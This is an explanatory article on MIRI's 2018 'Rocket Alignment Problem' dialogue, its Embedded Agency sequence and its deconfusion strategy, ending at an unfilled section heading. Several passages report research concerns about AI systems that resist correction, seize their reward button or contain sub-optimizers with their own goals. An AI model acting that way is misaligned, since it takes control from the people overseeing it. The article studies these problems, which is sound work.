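# The Rocket Alignment Problem and MIRI's case for deconfusion in late 2018

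## MIRI and the problems it was studying in 2018

"The Rocket Alignment Problem" is a fictional dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 3 October 2018 to explain an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) safety. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the dialogue uses a comparison with spaceflight to defend the theoretical research he and his colleagues did there. By the end of November, MIRI had published two companion texts. Embedded Agency is a series of posts on questions about intelligent agents that MIRI's researchers could not answer, and a strategy update explained why they thought it urgent to become less confused about such questions.

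MIRI was small, with seven research fellows and assistant fellows in early 2017 and about $2.3 million raised the previous year, according to its *2016 in review* (2017). Its staff expected AI research to lead eventually to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to reason and act across most domains at or above human level. They worked on the theory of alignment, or making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the institute's first research agenda, defined the term slightly more strictly, calling a smarter-than-human system "aligned" only if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Soares and Fallenstein did not expect such systems to be aligned by default. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so an agent with a carelessly chosen goal would have reason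 to take resources that people need, and to resist correction.

### The 2014 agenda

MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein doubted that testing alone would be enough for highly capable AI systems. They cited a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs, was set to make an oscillator. It turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have led to that design. They reasoned that a far more capable system could pass every test and still do something unforeseen afterwards, so its makers would need to understand why it should work. They would need an exact statement of the problem the system has to solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the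 system exists, but Soares and Fallenstein thought researchers could start on the statement at once.

Their model was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, which is far too large, but without the idea of it a programmer would struggle to say why any practical shortcut ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. (Chess did come with its rules already written down.)

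MIRI's agenda, which it called agent foundations, had six topics. Four concerned how an ideal agent should model the world, make decisions, handle the limits of its own deductions, and reason about agents smarter than itself. The other two were how to make an agent tolerate its programmers' mistakes and how to specify its goals.

In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*, Scott Garrabrant, who led the work by then, regrouped the same problems and added one on conflicts between the parts of an agent. The post also includes MIRI's ratings of its own progress, from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI rated its research on world-models and the limits of deduction 5 for both 2015 and 2016, but 2 for 2017. It rated decision theory 3 in all three years. These self-assessments suggest that progress had slowed in MIRI's most successful area before the public case for it appeared.

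Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski presented the regrouped problems to a wider audience as Embedded Agency, a sequence of illustrated posts published from 29 October to 8 November 2018. The posts appeared just after the rocket dialogue, though they describe research that MIRI had been doing for years. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) turned them into a single paper, *Embedded Agency*, which Demski expanded in 2020.

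### Alexei and Emmy

The paper opens with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. He is clever enough to hold in his head the whole game and every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

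Emmy is playing real life, and she is part of it. She has no screen or controller to separate her from the world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot hold an accurate model of it in her head. She can reason about herself and change herself. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so parts of her can break or work against the rest.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has already devised a good theory of Alexei, called AIXI. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could generate and weights each program by its length, halving the weight for every extra bit. After each observation, it drops the programs that would have produced something different. It then looks ahead through the possible sequences of actions and observations and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will keep choosing in the same way.

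Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because it has to be much bigger than the world it acts in. They accept that no computer can run it, since they think studying an impractical model can help theorists understand practical ones. But an approximation to AIXI would still be an approximation to Alexei, and Emmy faces some problems that Alexei does not have at all. Demski and Garrabrant use the name "embedded agency" for the missing theory, which would cover agents that are part of the world they reason about and smaller than it. They split it into four subproblems, which they say overlap heavily.

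The subproblem of embedded world-models asks how Emmy can represent a world that does not fit inside her. In the standard Bayesian account of learning, a reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and removes those that the evidence contradicts. The usual guarantees assume that the true world is on the list. Emmy's list cannot include it in full detail, because a complete model of the world would contain a complete model of Emmy, including that model. Without it, her probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and her estimate of even an average may be arbitrarily bad.

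Robust delegation is the problem of handing work to a more capable successor, whether that is a new machine or one's own later self. Suppose programmers reward an AI by pressing a button whenever they like what it does. A capable enough reward-seeker will get more reward by seizing the button than by pleasing the programmers. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed having the agent score its plans with its present estimate of what is valuable, so that a plan to tamper with the scoring gets a low score. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this removes the incentive to seize the button. The problem then lies in the estimate, because an agent that learns its values from people might find it easiest to give everyone a drug that makes them want only the drug.

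Subsystem alignment concerns the parts of the agent itself. Programmers often solve a hard problem by searching a large space of programs for one that performs well, and the winner may itself be an optimizer with a goal of its own. A search for a program that makes good pizza, for example, may find one whose goal is to knead dough. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the limits of testing with a program that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe and nobody can read the code. Among all the programs of a given length, some print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The longest such delay grows with program length faster than any computable function, so a test long enough to rule out a 0 soon becomes impossible to run. This is a worst case, and being able to read the code would change it completely. The argument was not in the 2018 posts. Demski added the material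 on limiting program length in the revision, according to *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* (2020).

The remaining topic is decision theory. Alexei chooses by trying each input to the function and picking the one with the best output. Emmy will take only one action, and that action is itself a fact about the world she is modelling, so it is unclear what she is comparing it with. MIRI's favourite illustration of this problem involves two banknotes.

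### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about the money. The world is a short program, U, which outputs 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if the agent takes the ten. The agent is a program too, A, and it has the source code of both. It follows this rule:

- Spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs 5 then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs y", where x and y may be 0, 5 or 10.
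- If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the five.
- Otherwise, take the ten.

Under this rule, the agent always takes the five if the search runs for long enough, even though one would expect the search to find nothing in favour of doing so.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a proof of P would imply the truth of P, it can prove P. In symbols, where □P means "P is provable", this is □(□P → P) → □P. In this case, P is the statement "if A outputs 5 then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0".

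1. Suppose that P has a proof. A long enough search will find it.
2. P is a statement of the kind the agent is looking for, with x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
3. U then outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the ten. In ordinary logic an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true, whatever comes after the "then". So the second half of P is true as well.
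5. A proof of P would therefore imply that P is true. The agent, knowing both programs, can prove this much.
6. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove P. It finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent's reasoning is logically valid. "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is vacuously true because the agent does not take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and more thinking does not fix the problem.

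They admit to having cheated slightly, because the rule requires a proof for taking the five but takes the ten by default. An agent that treated the bills equally would look for any proof of what each action leads to, shortest proofs first, and take whichever action came out better. That agent does take the ten here, since the genuine proof is very short. But a spurious proof can be short too, and it stays short when the world gets complicated. If U is replaced with a program that does the same thing in a more roundabout way, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

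The puzzle shows a gap in the usual tools for comparing actions. An agent that knows enough about itself to work out what it will do cannot use an ordinary "if" to assess actions it will not take, because any conclusion follows from a false condition. Conditional probability has the same problem, because the probability of a result given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. For an action the agent is certain not to take, this is zero divided by zero.

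Readers of the sequence on the forum LessWrong questioned its assumptions. One asked how Emmy, as a part of the world, could know her own source code perfectly, or even be sure that she was a computer. This reader thought such certainty looked dogmatic, and that an agent without it would have a reason to keep looking until it discovered that taking the ten pays ten. The objection is a fair one against the proof, which needs an agent with complete knowledge of both programs, but it matters less for the wider puzzle. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent which is 95 per cent sure of being in the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95 per cent. Doubt can also lead an agent to compare its options badly. For example, an agent might almost always take the left-hand path and go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines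 itself malfunctioning, so it goes left whatever is down the right-hand path.

Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns from experience. This helps in many cases, but a random act can have different consequences from a habitual one. For example, an employer who can predict a security guard's character might overlook one random theft but would never hire a habitual thief.

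Another reader, who said they had no expertise in logic, suggested a weaker logic in which a false condition does not imply everything. That would block step 4 but still leave open what the agent should believe about the action it does not take.

None of this is a forecast about real software. Commercial AI systems do not choose by proving theorems about their own source code, and people offered the two bills take the ten without trouble. Demski and Garrabrant say they are not worried about future machines getting stuck on inferences about their own actions. They are interested in the problem because people evidently do something sensible here and nobody can yet write down what it is. MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, the post that closed the sequence, also rejects the idea that future AI will run on second-order logic, or that each puzzle matches a particular way for an AI to fail.

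### Tiling agents and logical uncertainty

Löb's theorem also underlies an older MIRI problem. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of successors which reason as they do, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. A parent cannot check every action of a successor in advance, because a successor that predictable would be no smarter than the parent, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. If both rely on the same formal system, the parent needs to know that whatever the system proves safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, the system can establish this about a given action only if it can already prove that the action is safe, so the parent is back to checking actions one at a time. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around it for agents that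 use pure logic, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities or have limited computing power. They conceded that no realistic AI would look like their model, but argued, again by analogy with chess, that someone who cannot say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is too confused about the game to build a machine that plays with less. In MIRI's November 2018 strategy update, *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares (2018) mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem, with a paper to follow "soon. Or, at least, eventually." In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch first results for agents that do use probabilities, though they think such theorems still have a long way to go before they can offer much practical advice.

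Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated it with a closed box holding a Rube Goldberg machine, an elaborate contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know every part of the machine and still be unable to say which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of their beliefs. This assumption is hard to drop. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with all of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, and simple attempts to use an inconsistent assignment produce beliefs that fluctuate as proofs are found.

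Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, was MIRI's answer to the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The method treats each statement as a share that will be worth a dollar if the statement is true, and uses the share's price as the statement's probability. The prices must prevent any trader who relies on quick calculations from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. One of this condition's many consequences is that if the far digits of pi are too hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near ten cents. In its review of the year, MIRI called the work "possibly our most significant technical result to date" and said it had been surprisingly useful on tiling problems, where the institute had expected little progress.

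The guarantees mostly concern the long run, though, and the algorithm was never meant for use. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, described the result as having "only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering at all", and Soares quoted her with approval. He claimed only that the result gave a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics. That is modest for a safety organisation's best theorem, unless one already believes that such clues are what is missing.

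### Working forward

A reader of *Embedded Agents*, the first post of the sequence, asked how much of the alignment problem embedded agency made up and what the other large pieces were. Garrabrant, careful not to speak for MIRI, replied that the sequence was basically a repackaging of agent foundations. He said the 2014 agenda had listed things that would be useful to understand about aligning AI, while the sequence presented nearly the same problems as parts of one central mystery about how agents can exist inside the world. He did not think the overlap was a coincidence, because people had originally found the problems by asking what was still mysterious about intelligence.

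Garrabrant also thought that agent foundations was related to other alignment research roughly as science is to engineering. In his view, most alignment researchers start with a plan for safe AI, look for flaws in it, and try to fix them. His group started from what it already understood and built on that, hoping the original problem would eventually look easier. He illustrated the difference with an anecdote from Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Garrabrant had given Hubinger a puzzle about simple robots crossing a maze. Hubinger proposed solutions and looked for counterexamples to each, while Garrabrant's habit was to prove everything he could about the robots until one of the results was a solution.

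The comparison explains why Garrabrant could not answer the reader's question. Someone working back from a plan can list the missing pieces, but Garrabrant said he was still trying to find out what the other pieces were. He also acknowledged that research of this kind would probably still be relevant after a large change in how people build AI, and that it was more likely to help if AGI was still a long way off.

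## What "The Rocket Alignment Problem" argues and how well the comparison holds

Garrabrant could not say which parts of the alignment problem MIRI's puzzles would help with, which made the research hard to defend to anyone who asked what it was for. Yudkowsky's dialogue, published on MIRI's blog, presents that difficulty through fiction. It is set in a world where people fly aeroplanes, aim cannons well and talk about going to the Moon, but have neither Newton's physics nor calculus. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, whose initials also spell MIRI. Alfonso is a polite sceptic who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth and has read alarming stories about "spaceplanes" that evil spirits might possess.

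Beth's worry is more mundane. She thinks that a rocket launched straight at the Moon will not get there, and she cannot say what route would work instead. Yudkowsky's readers know the physics she is missing, so unlike Alfonso, they can see why she studies cannonballs and tiny vectors.

The comparison was three years old by then. Soares (2015), in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, asked readers to imagine a civilisation that learned to fly before it understood calculus or celestial mechanics. According to a later comment on the dialogue, the essay began as an attempt to rewrite an early draft of the dialogue as ordinary prose. Soares divided the work of a Moon mission more carefully than Beth does. Safety engineers make sure the rocket survives its launch and the crew can escape if it does not. Target selection is choosing a landing site. Alignment is plotting a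 route there, which he said was the part MIRI worked on.

Yudkowsky leaves most of the translation to the reader. The main parts correspond roughly as follows.

| In the dialogue | In AI |
|---|---|
| Evil spirits that possess spaceplanes | Popular stories about malevolent machines |
| Fins that keep a plane steady in high winds | Safety engineering for present-day systems |
| Detailed maps of the Moon | Choosing what a powerful system should aim for |
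| "Tiling positions", or firing a cannonball so that it circles the Earth again and again | Tiling agents, which approve successors that reason as they do |
| "Logical undiscreteness", or getting from changing accelerations to positions | Logical uncertainty |
| Steering fins that stop working high up | Ways of correcting a system that stop working after launch |

Some rows match more closely than others. One reviewer spent five minutes looking for a deep connection between tiling positions and tiling agents, and decided that the connection was mostly a pun. A repeating orbit is only one example of a trajectory, whereas an AI that builds its own successors needs its design to repeat. Logical undiscreteness is a better parallel, because Beth's mathematics assumes that rockets fly in straight lines, just as the standard theory of rational agents assumes that agents know every consequence of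 their beliefs.

### Beth's four arguments

Alfonso asks whether Beth is afraid that ill-intentioned people will build spaceplanes. She replies that the chance of a landing is practically the same whether Google, the US government or North Korea launches the rocket, because nobody knows how to aim one at any chosen place in the sky. Her point holds for a launch tomorrow, but over a longer period it matters more who builds the rockets, since some builders might wait for a theory and others would not.

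Alfonso also complains that nobody will ever reach the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees. She uses cannons because gunners have had good mathematics since the sixteenth century, while her colleagues cannot even prove that a realistic rocket, with its varying thrust and air friction, won't fly round the Earth in a perfect square. She studies an ideal cannonball on a perfectly round, airless Earth because anyone who could plot a soft landing on the Moon would find that problem easy. Her institute cannot solve it, so the institute is far from knowing how to reach the Moon. Failing at the cannonball problem does reveal ignorance, but someone could solve it and still have no idea how to reach the Moon, as Beth admits. She says all she can do is take the next manageable problem that confuses her and hope to be less confused afterwards.

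Alfonso suspects that Beth really wants the comfort of mathematical certainty. Beth says no theorem will make her feel reassured about rockets. She wants mathematics so that people can prove each other wrong. If one person says exactly what a design does in a given situation, another can find the mistake, and the first can try to repair the design. When she explains the difficulty to people with enormous flowcharts of gears and rudders, they tell her their rocket won't have that problem, and their plans are too vague for anyone to prove otherwise. A proof that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum wouldn't account for the wind. But someone could add steering jets to that rocket and have some chance of success, while she thinks there is almost none at present.

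Beth's last argument is about plans that only sound promising. Alfonso suggests aiming at the place where the Moon will be when the rocket arrives, then adds steering fins. When asked to sketch the rocket's path, he says that it goes from the Earth to the Moon. Beth tells him that even if a plan has many plausible parts and nobody has convincingly explained how it would fail, its chance of success is still roughly 0 per cent. She says a plan that seems certain to work in good conditions might deserve 85 per cent.

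### The physics that Beth lacks

Some arithmetic shows why Beth's odd-sounding problems were the right ones. A dropped ball speeds up by 9.81 metres per second every second. To find how far it falls in the first second, one can divide the second into equal steps, assume the ball keeps its starting speed throughout each step, and add up the distances. Ten steps give 4.41 metres, a hundred give 4.86 and a thousand give 4.90. The sums approach a limit of 4.905 metres, half of 9.81. Beth's colleagues have noticed that their sums approach a limit, and calculus would give them that limit directly.

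Now suppose that a cannon fires the ball horizontally. The ball still falls 4.9 metres in the first second, but the ground curves away beneath it. On a sphere of radius R, the surface drops below a flat line by about d²/2R over a short distance d. A ball moving at speed v covers a distance vt in time t, so the ground drops by v²t²/2R while the ball falls by gt²/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The two are equal when

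v = √(gR).

With g at 9.81 m/s² and R at 6,371 km, this comes to about 7.9 km/s. At that speed the ball never gets closer to the ground. It returns to its starting point after about 84 minutes with the same velocity and goes round again, which solves the tiling positions problem.

The same theory explains why aiming at the Moon fails. The Moon moves at about 1 km/s, so in a three-day flight it travels some 265,000 km, or about 76 times its own width. Alfonso's idea of aiming ahead of it is sensible, but he can't work out how far ahead to aim without knowing how long the flight will take. A ball that leaves the Earth at 11.1 km/s takes about five days to cover the 384,000 km to the Moon's orbit, because the Earth's gravity slows it almost to a stop. At a constant 11.1 km/s, it would take less than ten hours. If the ball starts at 11.2 km/s, less than one per cent faster, the trip takes about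 two days. (These figures ignore the air and the Moon's gravity.) During the three days' difference, the Moon moves another quarter of a million kilometres.

Alfonso plans to keep the Moon in the viewport and steer back whenever the rocket drifts off course. Fins can't steer a rocket in space because there is no air to push against, so every correction uses fuel. To turn round soon after launch, a pilot would have to cancel about 11 km/s, nearly all the speed gained at launch. The Apollo crews could correct their course to the Moon with small engine burns because they were already nearly on the right one. A pilot can use Newton's theory to work out the launch speed, direction and time that make small corrections enough, while someone steering by eye would have to find all three through failed attempts.

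### Why a research problem need not match a failure

Alfonso keeps asking what would go wrong if Beth's institute left a problem unsolved. He imagines pilots looking out of their viewports and crying that their vectors are not tiny enough. Beth replies that he is assuming too direct a link between the mathematics and the rocket. The problem with lacking calculus is that nobody can work out a flight in the first place, not that a single part of the flight fails.

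Soares had made the same point about AI in 2015. He was concerned that the best theories of rational agents, which ignored the limits of deduction, did not fit the best practical designs. He did not picture a particular system causing a catastrophe because it mishandled logical uncertainty. In a forum comment that also predates the dialogue, he argued that such research should help with many kinds of failure at once. For example, he thought a basic understanding of how to reason about actions one does not take would help people understand the first AGI systems in general, which would make deception or unstable goals easier to prevent.

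In *Embedded Curiosities*, MIRI described the danger as developers building powerful systems while still thinking about them with the wrong basic concepts. MIRI also doubted that ordinary AI research would correct those concepts along the way, because it is possible to build a mind without understanding it, as evolution did when it produced human brains by brute-force search.

This answers a common misunderstanding, but it also makes the research harder to check. If a puzzle need not correspond to any failure, critics cannot dismiss it for lacking one, and MIRI cannot point to a failure that solving it would prevent. Soares recognised this difficulty. He wrote that it is easy to say in hindsight that the first rocket theorists should have invented calculus and studied gravitation. But at the time, he noted, they could also have studied aether or Aristotelian physics, and it might not have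 been obvious which subjects would prove fruitless.

He did propose a benchmark. Suppose researchers had an extremely powerful computer with internet access, an automated factory and plenty of money. If they could program it to reliably make as much diamond as possible, he thought, they would have completed a large share of alignment research. That is a reasonable test for the whole programme, but researchers can't use it to judge whether a particular theorem is progress towards that goal.

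### Objections to the comparison

Several readers on LessWrong noticed that Yudkowsky never explains why anyone has to solve the aiming problem before launch. In the story, a miss only loses the rocket. One reader wrote an extra scene in which Beth fears that the first powerful rocket to miss the Moon will destroy the Earth, since MIRI feared something similar from AGI. Another reader replied that a comparison only has to hold in the respects its author uses it for, and that Yudkowsky was using this one to describe a kind of work. He had presented the dialogue as building on MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk with sections on why alignment is necessary and why it is hard. The reply is fair, but it does not support Beth's claim that rocket alignment is the most urgent safety problem because it will take the longest to solve. That follows only if people need the answer by the first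 launch.

One reader sided with Alfonso, saying they would send spaceplanes into orbit, notice that heading straight for the Moon was not working, and fit a rough curve relating the Moon's position to the rocket's thrust. A defender of the dialogue answered that basic research does not work like that, and that ignoring calculus is the wrong decision in the story. The history of astronomy gives the objection some support, since Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses by fitting curves to observations, decades before Newton explained why. But Kepler could watch the planets without risk. With AI, the method depends on weak systems behaving enough like strong ones for people to learn from them safely.

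Another critic thought the analogy was bad because rockets are much easier and safer to test than a superintelligence. If so, the difference strengthens Beth's case for theory, because people who cannot risk failed launches have fewer ways to learn besides theory.

The most damaging objection came from a self-described fan of MIRI who was sceptical of its approach. Someone who knows how objects move in space, and can control a rocket's thrust, knows most of what they need to reach the Moon. But someone with a theory of how ideal agents reason would still not know what goals to give an AI, or which part of its design to adjust so that it has those goals. An AI's behaviour also depends on what it perceives, and it may perceive much more than its makers can. The reviewer suggested that in a fairer story the engineers would be unsure what was out in space and what exactly the Moon was.

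Soares's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* had already given part of the reply by treating choosing a target as a separate job from hitting it. In the discussion below the essay, a defender of MIRI listed five ways to fail, only one of which was giving a system the wrong goal despite knowing how to specify goals. The others included not understanding how a system represents its goals and not realising that it has any. The list is a good argument that choosing the target is only part of the problem, but it does not show that a theory of ideal reasoning would solve the rest, in the way that Newton's theory tells a pilot when to fire the engine.

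A reader who was new to MIRI's research when the dialogue appeared said that the dialogue made them less convinced of the research's value. They expected AI researchers to be much more competent than the spaceplane engineers. Alfonso is certainly slow, and Beth has an unfair advantage over him. She suspects that the air gets calmer higher up and that fins stop working there, and Yudkowsky's readers already know that she is right, but they had no such way to know whether MIRI's guesses about AI were right.

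The defender who answered Alfonso's supporter also said that Yudkowsky meant the story to explain his view of the field, not as evidence for it. If so, Alfonso's slowness doesn't weaken the argument, but the story gives no reason to think AI researchers are in Beth's position.

The same reply addresses the story's assumption that there is a theory like Newton's to be found. Physics had such a theory, but whether intelligence has one is a separate dispute. The defender advised treating the dialogue as a description of one way the world might be, then looking for evidence about which world we are in. A critic of the 2015 essay had doubted that such a theory could come early enough to be useful, comparing MIRI to tenth-century Chinese philosophers doing safety research for the Saturn V, the Apollo moon rocket, based on what they knew about fire arrows. The answer was that MIRI's work was more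 like Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity, which would have been hard but much easier than engineering a Saturn V so far in advance. That is a good answer if calculus and gravity are what the rocket will need, but nobody in the tenth century could have known that they were.

### The "roughly 0%" rule

Beth's rule about promising plans makes a much stronger claim than the rest of her case. She says that a rocket might work in real life if someone can reason rigorously about why it should work in principle, and that otherwise it definitely won't. Her only reservation is Cromwell's rule, the advice never to give a factual claim a probability of exactly zero.

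Simple geometry supports Beth's argument about rockets. The Moon fills about one part in 200,000 of the whole sky, so a straight shot in a random direction would almost certainly miss. To apply the same reasoning to AI, one would have to show that the acceptable outcomes are a similarly small target and that nothing in ordinary development steers systems towards them, and Beth doesn't argue for either claim.

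Beth's own world also contains a counterexample to her rule. Its engineers built working aeroplanes without calculus, so plans that nobody could justify rigorously must sometimes have succeeded there, presumably after several crashes. Beth says she expects celestial rocketry to be unusually difficult, even compared with building rockets on Earth. If so, her rule might hold for a first attempt, but it would not hold for a series of attempts that people survive and learn from. The dialogue contains no argument that people won't get such a series.

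Beth's exchange with Alfonso supports a weaker rule, which would have been enough for her purposes. When a plan's supporters cannot describe how it would work even in a simplified case, other people cannot assess it and should not rely on it.

### Reception on LessWrong

In early 2020 LessWrong members voted on the best posts of 2018, and the dialogue came second out of 75, behind *Embedded Agents*. Only 59 of 430 eligible members took part, and half the posts received 17 votes or fewer, according to the forum's *2018 Review*. The dialogue, like all but one of the posts, drew at least one negative vote. Yudkowsky had founded the site, so the high ranking is little evidence of how outsiders received the dialogue.

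The comments were more divided than the ranking suggests. One member said they had not properly understood before why MIRI studied decision theory and tiling agents. They had assumed that MIRI expected future systems to fail in those particular ways, and now saw that it was looking for confusions that a basic theory might clear up. Others had learned little from the dialogue, and one admirer wondered how well it worked on people who did not already agree. Another reader got tired after six or seven paragraphs and started skimming. The reviewer who wanted a less certain Moon called the dialogue "pretty good" and said it had neither raised nor lowered their opinion of MIRI.

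## The November 2018 strategy of deconfusion and private research

"The Rocket Alignment Problem" explains why Beth studies cannonballs, but barely covers how MIRI hoped to find its own missing theory. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, addressed this in the strategy update of 22 November 2018. Other staff wrote parts of the update, but Soares endorsed all of it. He described a new line of research in very general terms and announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private from then on.

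### What Soares meant by deconfusion

Soares used "deconfusion" to mean making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His first example was infinity. When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. Done naively, this gives 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused about infinity.

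In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor resolved this confusion by pairing off the members of infinite collections to compare their sizes. If eight new items go in front of the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, the longer list still pairs off exactly with the original. The new items go with 1 to 8, the old 1 goes with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on, so adding eight doesn't change the size. But "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer. Removing the infinitely many numbers from 9 upwards leaves eight numbers, while removing all the numbers leaves none. Soares was no Cantor, but at 20 he was no longer confused about this. He stressed that once somebody has done the hard work, other people can learn the result quite easily.

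He also pointed to Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic effects by following an intuition that he could express only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and, in Soares's telling, reduced it to three lines of mathematics. (Maxwell used about 20 equations, which later physicists condensed.) Soares hoped MIRI's ideas could be condensed in the same way, though most of his colleagues didn't expect alignment to compress nearly as well.

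Soares believed something similar had already happened with AI risk. He wrote that in 1998 even people who later became serious thinkers on the subject said things like "the economy's already superintelligent" or suggested that someone could just unplug the machine. By 2018 a 14-year-old could avoid those mistakes by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to Soares, machine-learning researchers began to take AI risk seriously only after the idea's main proponents had clarified their concepts. He may be right, but deep learning also began to produce impressive results at about that time, which would have made the risk easier to take seriously anyway.

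### Why better concepts might matter

Soares expected AI systems more capable than people to apply enormous optimization to whatever they were pursuing. He argued that the more powerful a system was, the more precisely its makers would need to aim it. He suspected that existing concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were too vague for this, partly because he had to take care to avoid nonsense when he explained the two words himself.

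He also shared the worry, from *Embedded Curiosities*, that developers could reach AGI without better concepts. Nearly all modern neural networks learn by gradient descent. A training program measures the network's error on some examples, works out which small change to each of the network's internal numbers would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats. In symbols, each step is

w ← w − η∇L(w),

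where w is the list of numbers, L is the error, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is the size of the step. People can follow this rule successfully without knowing what the finished network is pursuing, if it is pursuing anything. Soares took MIRI's comparison with evolution a step further. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes and ended up with people who want ice cream and use birth control.

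Soares illustrated the vagueness with Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat the human champions at chess and Go. Nobody needs to worry about either taking over the world, even on an implausibly large computer, because they only reason about a board. Some alignment problems therefore seem to start when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. Ancient people reasoned about the world well enough without ever considering the correct laws of physics, so considering them can't be a requirement. Reasoning about the real world might mean building small representations of reality, but then one has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's muddled picture of a forest full of spirits counts and a chessboard doesn't. Soares had no answer and suspected that the questions were confused too.

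Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger posted the update on LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), and one reader there thought MIRI was causing some of the confusion itself. In machine learning, "optimization" usually means finding the highest or lowest point of a mathematical function. MIRI also used the word for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences, which the reader considered a very different activity. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't remove Soares's worry that optimization in the first sense would produce a system that optimizes in the second. We can distinguish the two meanings and still not know when that will happen.

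Soares had several reasons for thinking MIRI could make progress. He thought it had already cleared up some confusions, citing logical induction and several ideas in decision theory. Its staff liked foundational questions, many had studied physics, and their ideas increasingly carried over from one problem to another. These are MIRI's judgements of itself. He also thought the excitement around deep learning made 2018 a good time to look for a theory, even though MIRI did not focus on neural networks. He expected some confusions to clear up only after others had, which was a reason to start early but would also limit how much a larger team could speed up the work.

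### The research that began in 2017

MIRI moved much of its effort to new research in early 2017, which may partly explain why it rated that year's progress on its older problems so low. The new work came from separate ideas of Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, who had started on a precursor about three years before the update.

The most ambitious part was a search for an alternative to gradient descent that would be as widely applicable, but designed from the start so that people could understand and aim the result. MIRI did not expect it to compete on speed or convenience. Researchers were also looking for parts of thinking that they could make very transparent without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. They were also building software to experiment with alignment problems that they considered deeper than any previously put into a computer environment. Soares gave no technical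 details, but he offered recruits a sample question about whether there is a "loophole-free" way to limit the amount of optimization inside an optimizer.

Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language with a strict type system. A function's type specifies what kind of data it takes in and returns, and the compiler rejects code whose types do not fit together. Soares liked the clear feedback from asking whether a program passed this check or whether a proof existed. The check catches many mistakes, but a program can pass it and still solve the wrong problem. Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer, joined that November, according to a fundraising post by MIRI (2018).

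MIRI continued its agent foundations research alongside the new projects and was still recruiting for it, but "at a much slower pace". Agent foundations had always needed an unusual kind of mathematician, whereas Soares thought good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work. The purpose of both was deconfusion, and Soares warned that people not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new research either.

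Another LessWrong reader wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like. He argued that any program that can recognise a cat will be very complicated, however it is produced. The best he could suggest was to build it from reusable units about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them. Soares had already said that MIRI's algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures "anytime soon", so no one could test them against this objection. Soares accepted that for now the case for the research rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

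### Why MIRI stopped publishing most of its results

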